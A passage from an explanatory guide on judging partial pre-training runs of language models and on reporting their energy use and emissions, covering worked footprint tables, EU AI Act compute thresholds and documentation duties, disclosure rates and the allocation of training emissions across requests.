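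doublings until the options are level = current gap ÷ loss of gap per doubling

In *No Second Run*, the main run led the second pilot by 4.87 points at 1 trillion tokens and by 3.46 at 3 trillion, so the gap shrank by about 0.9 points per doubling. At that rate, the second pilot's recipe would catch up after another 3.9 doublings, at about 45 trillion tokens. At the main run's budget of 11.8 trillion, the main run's recipe would still lead by about 1.7 points. This estimate is rough because it uses only two measurements from single runs, but the budget is well short of the crossing point.

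A partial lead is good evidence that an option will win at full length when:

- the pilot uses the full-size model, or the lead is steady or growing across at least three smaller sizes;
- the gap is several times the variation between seeds, and its trend does not bring it to zero before the end of the budget;
- every option is at the same point of its learning-rate schedule, with settings tuned for its own size;
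- the developer measures what matters in the end, which for most models means scores after some fine-tuning.

A partial result is weak evidence when the options differ in something whose effect depends on scale or training length, such as how often to repeat data, how strictly to filter it, how long the warm-up lasts, or whether to use a method that helps mainly late in training. It is also weak evidence for choosing among the few best candidates, because their order is the least stable. In both cases the developer should take two or three candidates to the next scale instead of one.

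Predicting the final loss requires stricter conditions than predicting the order. The developer needs finished runs of at least three lengths, preferably more, and should trust the fit for only about one or two doublings beyond the longest. Predicting a run of 10 trillion tokens therefore requires a pilot of at least 2.5 trillion, which takes a quarter of the full run's compute.

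## Report the run and its footprint

Readers can check a footprint only if the developer publishes the inputs as well as the total. Léobet and colleagues published enough about the French model Lucie for a reader to find a mistake. They estimated that training used about 76 cubic metres of water on site, but their rate of 0.07 litres per kilowatt-hour gives only about 36 cubic metres for Lucie's 520 MWh. They had multiplied the whole supercomputer's water use by 5 per cent, which was Lucie's share of only one part of the machine. That part draws less than half of the machine's electricity.

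### What to publish

Bashir and colleagues, who work at Amazon, say developers can now report the energy used for the final run (including idle machines and the building), manufacturing emissions based on public data, and emissions from electricity calculated using the local grid's average carbon intensity. They also want developers to estimate the size of anything left out. Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, would add the type and number of chips, the duration, the estimation method, water use and the models the new one was built from.

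Suppose a developer plans to train a dense model with 20 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, and stops after 500 billion to decide whether to continue. The run is invented, but the manufacturing emissions data come from the Lucie assessment.

| Item | Entry | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 6.0 × 10²² FLOP | 6 × 20 billion × 500 billion |
| Chip-hours | 49,152 on H100s, including crashes | 512 chips × 96 hours |
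| Average power | 0.95 kW per chip, metered at the racks, so servers and network are included | 7.6 kW per server ÷ 8 chips |
| PUE | 1.2, the data centre's yearly average | – |
| Energy | 56.0 MWh | 49,152 × 0.95 × 1.2 |
| Emissions, location-based | 19.6 tCO2e | 56.0 MWh × 0.35 kg/kWh (grid average for the year) |
| Emissions, market-based | 5.6 tCO2e | 56.0 MWh × 0.10 kg/kWh (contracts, matched yearly) |
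| Making the servers and chips | 0.7 tCO2e | 49,152 × 13.8 g |
| Experiments before the run | 120,000 chip-hours, 115 MWh, 40.3 tCO2e | 120,000 × 0.8 kW × 1.2 × 0.35 kg/kWh |
| Left out | Storage and cooling equipment, the building, staff | – |

The 13.8 grams per chip-hour comes from spreading 514 kg, for one chip and its share of the server, over five years at 85 per cent use. Readers can check the entries by calculating two figures from them. The chips averaged 34 per cent of their peak speed over all reserved hours, which is plausible, and the run used about 930 MWh per 10²⁴ FLOP, which is within the usual range for H100s.

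The evaluation needs its own entries, because the footprint doesn't tell a reader how to interpret the score.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tokens seen and planned | 500 billion of 2 trillion (25%), no repeated text |
| Form of partial run | Stopped run with a cooldown |
| Learning-rate schedule | Constant after warm-up, then linear to zero from 400 to 500 billion tokens |
| Score | 61.4% on the average of ten named tests |
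| Baseline | 58.9%, older design with 20 billion parameters, same text |
| Baseline's own budget | Short run, 500 billion of 500 billion planned, 6.0 × 10²² FLOP |
| Seeds | One per design; the gain varied by 0.5 points (standard deviation) across three seeds of a 1-billion-parameter model |
| Rule set beforehand | Continue if the lead is at least 1.5 points |

If the developer resumes from the checkpoint at 400 billion tokens, the cooldown becomes extra work. The chips will process 2.1 trillion tokens to produce a model trained on 2 trillion, and the final energy figure should include all 2.1 trillion.

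### What EU law requires

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models (models that can perform a wide range of tasks) to keep technical documentation that covers computational resources and energy consumption. If the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, requests the documentation, providers must supply it. They don't have to publish it, and the FAQ doesn't list emissions among the required contents.

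The Act's wording is "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". The Green Software Foundation explains that a provider without measurements may estimate the energy from the compute.

Three compute thresholds determine who has which duties:

| Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP, for a model that generates language, or images or video from text | The Commission normally treats it as a general-purpose model |
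| One third of the original model's training compute | Someone who modifies the model becomes a provider and must document the modification |
| 10²⁵ FLOP in total | The Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the provider must notify the Commission, assess risks and report serious incidents |

The invented model is below the first threshold at 500 billion tokens, but it will exceed it, at 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, if the developer finishes the run. The first threshold is only indicative. Lucie is below it, at about 9.7 × 10²² FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule, but Léobet and colleagues describe it as a general-purpose model. Providers of open-source models can be exempt from the technical documentation unless the model poses systemic risk.

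These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

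How strictly the energy duty applies is in dispute. Providers can show compliance by following a Code of Practice. In October 2025 the EU lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky complained that the Code unlawfully excuses providers when energy data are missing (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). The Commission replied that it could only judge the Code as a whole (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). The Ombudswoman closed her inquiry in October 2026 and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims for energy data (European Ombudsman, 2026, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*).

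The Commission has also consulted on how to measure the energy used to train and run AI models, which may lead to an energy and emissions label, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. But the Commission lacks a legal basis for such a label under the Act, according to MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system*.

### Whether unfinished and abandoned runs count

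Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider should count toward the 10²⁵ threshold all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Their list of examples doesn't mention abandoned pre-training runs, so three of the answers below are inferences from the general rule.

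| Work | Counts? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A run in progress, including the tokens still planned | Yes | Stated |
| An abandoned run whose parameters the developer discards | No | Inferred |
| An abandoned run whose checkpoint becomes the start of the new model | Yes | Inferred from the rule on reusing parameters |
| A copy cooled down only for evaluation | No | Inferred from the rule on diagnostic work |
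| Generating private synthetic training data, including discarded samples | Yes | Stated |
| Failed experiments in generating synthetic data | No | Stated |
| Exploratory research and model evaluations | No | Stated |
| Training a larger model whose outputs teach a smaller one (distillation) | No | Stated |

Suppose a developer abandons a run after 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and trains a new model from random parameters with 9 × 10²⁴. Only the second run counts, so the model stays below the threshold. If the new run starts from the abandoned checkpoint instead, the total is 1.7 × 10²⁵ and the model exceeds the threshold, although the developer used the same amount of compute in both cases.

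A provider has to estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ operations, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. The notification should give the compute to two significant figures and describe the estimation method. Providers may estimate the number of operations from the model's architecture or from chip usage, and every operation counts the same, whatever the number format.

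The Commission accepts an error of up to 30 per cent of the reported estimate. A provider who estimates 8.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP may therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10²⁵, so a model with an estimate just below the threshold may have crossed it. Outsiders can rarely estimate compute to within 30 per cent, and even Epoch AI's "confident" label allows errors of up to a factor of 3.

The legal total is also a poor basis for estimating a project's energy use, because it leaves out most experiments and failed runs. For Olmo 3, work outside the final runs took more than 80% of the GPU-hours.

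### How much developers disclose

Most models are published without footprint data. Hugging Face, the largest public collection of AI models, hosts more than two million repositories. *Hugging Carbon* found that 2,422 of them had the emissions field filled in and fewer than 200 had further energy or emissions details in their descriptions, so under 0.2 per cent had any footprint data. Three years earlier, *Exploring the Carbon Footprint of Hugging Face's ML Models* (2023) found that the share of models with reported emissions had stalled.

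*Hugging Carbon* also compared its estimates with the totals that developers had published for 292 models. About 74 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of 2 of the published total, and about 18 per cent were off by more than a factor of 3. The comparison covers only models whose developers chose to report.

Disclosure is better for well-known models, but still incomplete. Raza and colleagues list ten released between 2020 and 2024. They give developer-reported emissions totals for four (BLOOM, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1) and estimates for five, and found nothing for Mistral 7B. Their estimate for GPT-4 ranges from 4,240 to 18,870 tonnes. Reported totals can also be incomplete. Meta's figure of 8,930 tonnes for Llama 3.1 leaves out server components other than the GPUs.

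### Spreading training emissions over use

Training emits greenhouse gases before anyone uses the model. Under the corporate standard of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used set of accounting rules, a company simply reports them in the year they occur. Someone who wants to know the footprint of a single request needs another method, and Bashir and colleagues start from

training emissions per request = total training emissions ÷ requests over the model's lifetime

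A reported carbon footprint depends on what the developer includes. BLOOM's is 24.7 tonnes of CO2 equivalent counting only the chips' electricity, and 123.8 tonnes counting the whole project.

The number of requests is harder to estimate. The models Bashir and colleagues examined stayed in service for roughly 13 to 25 months, and nobody knows in advance how popular a model will be. Requests to the same model also differ in energy use by a factor of 6 to 25, so a short question's share of the training footprint is very different if the developer divides the footprint by computing time instead of by number of requests.

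Bashir and colleagues multiply these factors and conclude that two defensible figures for the same model can differ by a factor of more than 100. Their ranges multiply to between 60 and 250, so their conclusion holds only towards the upper end.

They also calculated training's share of the emissions per request for a model whose training used about 45,000 MWh.

| What the training total covers | 10 million requests a day | 100 million a day | 2.5 billion a day | 10 billion a day |
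|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final run only | 94% | 63% | 6% | 2% |
| Whole project | 99% | 89% | 25% | 8% |

A company that leaves training out of its per-request figure omits almost all of a little-used model's footprint but very little of a popular model's.

They propose starting with a cautious forecast of lifetime use, revising it every quarter or year, and correcting the figure when the model retires. Suppose training emitted 10,000 tonnes and the developer expects 20 billion requests, so it assigns 0.5 grams to each one. If the model retires after 8 billion requests, the developer has assigned only 4,000 tonnes. Spreading the remaining 6,000 tonnes over the same requests raises the final figure to 1.25 grams per request.

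This keeps emissions from going uncounted, but the correct figure is available only after customers have chosen their model. It works worst for open models, which anyone can run privately. Bashir and colleagues suggest estimating the use of open models from downloads or surveys, which gives only the order of magnitude.

Successor models raise a further problem. If every company that fine-tunes Llama 3 reports all of its training emissions, the same tonnes appear thousands of times, and if none does, they may appear nowhere. Bashir and colleagues describe three options, none of which is an accepted convention:

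- The original developer reports the training emissions, and later users report only their own work.
- The developer publishes a share for each download or request, which users add to their own totals.
- Each user reports a fraction of its choice and explains the method.

The first option is best for adding up the whole field's emissions, because it counts each tonne once. It is misleading for comparing models, because a fine-tuned model appears to have almost no emissions.

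The emissions from fine-tuning are uncertain too. Raza and colleagues estimate that the 146 documented derivatives of Llama 3 took between 0.5 and 3 times the compute of the original, which used 7.7 million GPU-hours. Their stated inputs don't support this, because at their maximum of 500 GPU-hours each, 146 derivatives take 73,000 GPU-hours, less than 1 per cent of the original. It would take 7,700 derivatives of that size to use half as much compute as the original. There may be that many undocumented ones, but nobody has counted their compute.

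### Checking a claim of "x times less energy"

Lucie's footprint of 21.1 tonnes is lower than the roughly 31 tonnes published for Llama 2 7B. Léobet and colleagues decline to claim that Lucie was more efficient, because the two models differ in chips, electricity, number of tokens and target performance, and only Lucie's total includes manufacturing.

Suppose a developer announces a model trained with ten times less energy than a well-known one, 100 MWh against 1,000. These questions test the claim:

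1. Do both figures cover the same equipment? If the 100 MWh covers only the GPUs and the 1,000 MWh covers the whole data centre, adding servers and cooling at Olmo 3's rates brings the new model to 209 MWh. The saving falls to 4.8 times.
2. Did both models train on the same chips? If the older chips used three times as much energy per FLOP, the new method accounts for a saving of only 1.6 times. Anyone retraining the old design on new chips would get the rest.
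3. Are the models equally good, and did the old one need its full budget to get there? If it had already matched the new model halfway through its run, the old design would need about 167 MWh on the new chips, less than the new model's 209.
4. Did the new model start from existing parameters or learn from a larger model's outputs? If so, the claim leaves out the energy that went into the earlier model.
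5. How much energy did the experiments take, for both models?
6. Is the saving in energy, or in emissions? A move to a cleaner grid cuts only the emissions.
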